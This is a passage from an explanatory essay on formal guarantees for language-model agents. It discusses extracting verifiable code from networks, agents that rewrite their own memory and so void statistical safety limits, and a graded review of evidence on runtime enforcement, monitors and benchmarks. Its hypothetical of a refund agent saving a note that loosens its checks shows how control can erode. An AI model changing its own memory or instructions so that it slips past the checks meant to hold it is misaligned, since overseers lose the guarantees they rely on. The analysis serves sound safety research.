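Readers can infer some of what programmers meant from an ordinary program's source code. For example, a function called `refund_if_verified` is obviously wrong if it never reads the warehouse record. Readers cannot infer intent this way from a neural network's weights. Barke and Murali add that an agent's "program" is scattered across its prompts, tools, memories, policies and plans, so the retailer cannot answer "which system?" by pointing to one file.

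Max Tegmark, a co-author of the position paper, describes a way to recover readable code from a network in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote the algorithm it found as Python code. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted code, so people would have to run that code instead of the network to benefit from it. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so it may be easier to write a readable model of an environment than to extract a readable policy from a network that acts in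 it.

Randomness is less of an obstacle than it seems. Barke and Murali point out that ordinary software has long behaved predictably even though it relies on unpredictable mechanisms, such as the scheduler that decides which task a processor runs next, because engineers limit what those mechanisms may do.

A more serious obstacle is that agents change. An agent can rewrite its own memory, plans and instructions while it runs. If the refund agent saves the note "photographs from regular customers are reliable", it behaves differently from then on, even though its weights are the same. The proof about the program that blocks unverified payments still holds, because it does not depend on how the agent makes decisions. But the 1.62% limit no longer holds, because the retailer estimated it from logs of an agent without the note. A new prompt or language model has the same effect. A vendor should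 be able to say which changes cancel a guarantee and who would notice them.

A specification's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. If a vision model decides from photographs whether *verified(x)* is true, replacing that model changes which refunds the rule allows. Customers can choose photographs that fool the current model, so its error rate on honest photographs understates how often it will be wrong in use. The retailer also needs the definition of the log, since the verdict can depend on it.

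### How strong the evidence is

The broadest assessment of work on language-model agents is the 2026 review by Dantas and colleagues. They searched six databases in May 2026 for studies from 2022 onwards and found 71 distinct records. One reviewer excluded 24 after reading titles and abstracts and nine more after reading the full texts, which left 38.

They then rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a four-level scheme from clinical medicine. A claim starts at "high" and drops a level for each of four faults: weak study design, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. If a claim is rated "very low", the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

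| Claim | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | One benchmark, 16 agents | Moderate |
| Over 90% of the temporal-logic formulas that language models write are grammatical | At least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language have the right meaning | One benchmark | Very low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves 100% compliance in closed domains | Two studies | Very low |
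| Checks of an agent's workflow find structural defects in under a second | One study, 18 workflows | Very low |
| Probabilistic monitors warn up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very low |
| Enforcement lowers the rate of safe, completed tasks | One study | Very low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | One study | Very low |
| Language models complete 86% of proofs in Dafny | One study | Very low |

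The two better-supported claims are that agents do badly on a test and that models write formulas a parser accepts. Neither shows that a formal guarantee works. Even these ratings are generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low". Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that rule to move every rating down one level, but "low" is two levels below "high", so under the normal rule all nine claims would be rated "very low".

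A low rating means that the number in a claim may go out of date, as the planning-language figures already have. It does not mean that the claim is false. The ratings also do not show whether a claim matches its source, and the claim about safe, completed tasks does not match its source.

GRADE is also a poor measure of theorems. Nobody has to replicate the proof about the calls that the enforcement system Agent-C allows. Replication would show whether Agent-C's formulas match the company's policy, and whether agents still finish their work in a business the researchers did not choose. The retailer needs both theorems and measurements, and so far the theorems are much stronger.

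The review is unusually open about its weaknesses. It has no preregistered protocol and no individual screening records. Of its 38 studies, 15 were preprints and 12 were rated as having a high risk of bias. The review leaves out companies' internal systems and neural-network verification that does not involve agents, so its ratings do not apply to the older methods for controllers and chips.

In September 2026, three of the review's authors repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. All three agreed on 32, which is well above chance. But all three, including the original reviewer, now rejected three studies that the review had included. They also accepted ten that the first search had missed, although these were already available in May. Another ten that all three accepted were in the original 38, so if the second search was a fair sample, the first found only about half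 of the relevant work.
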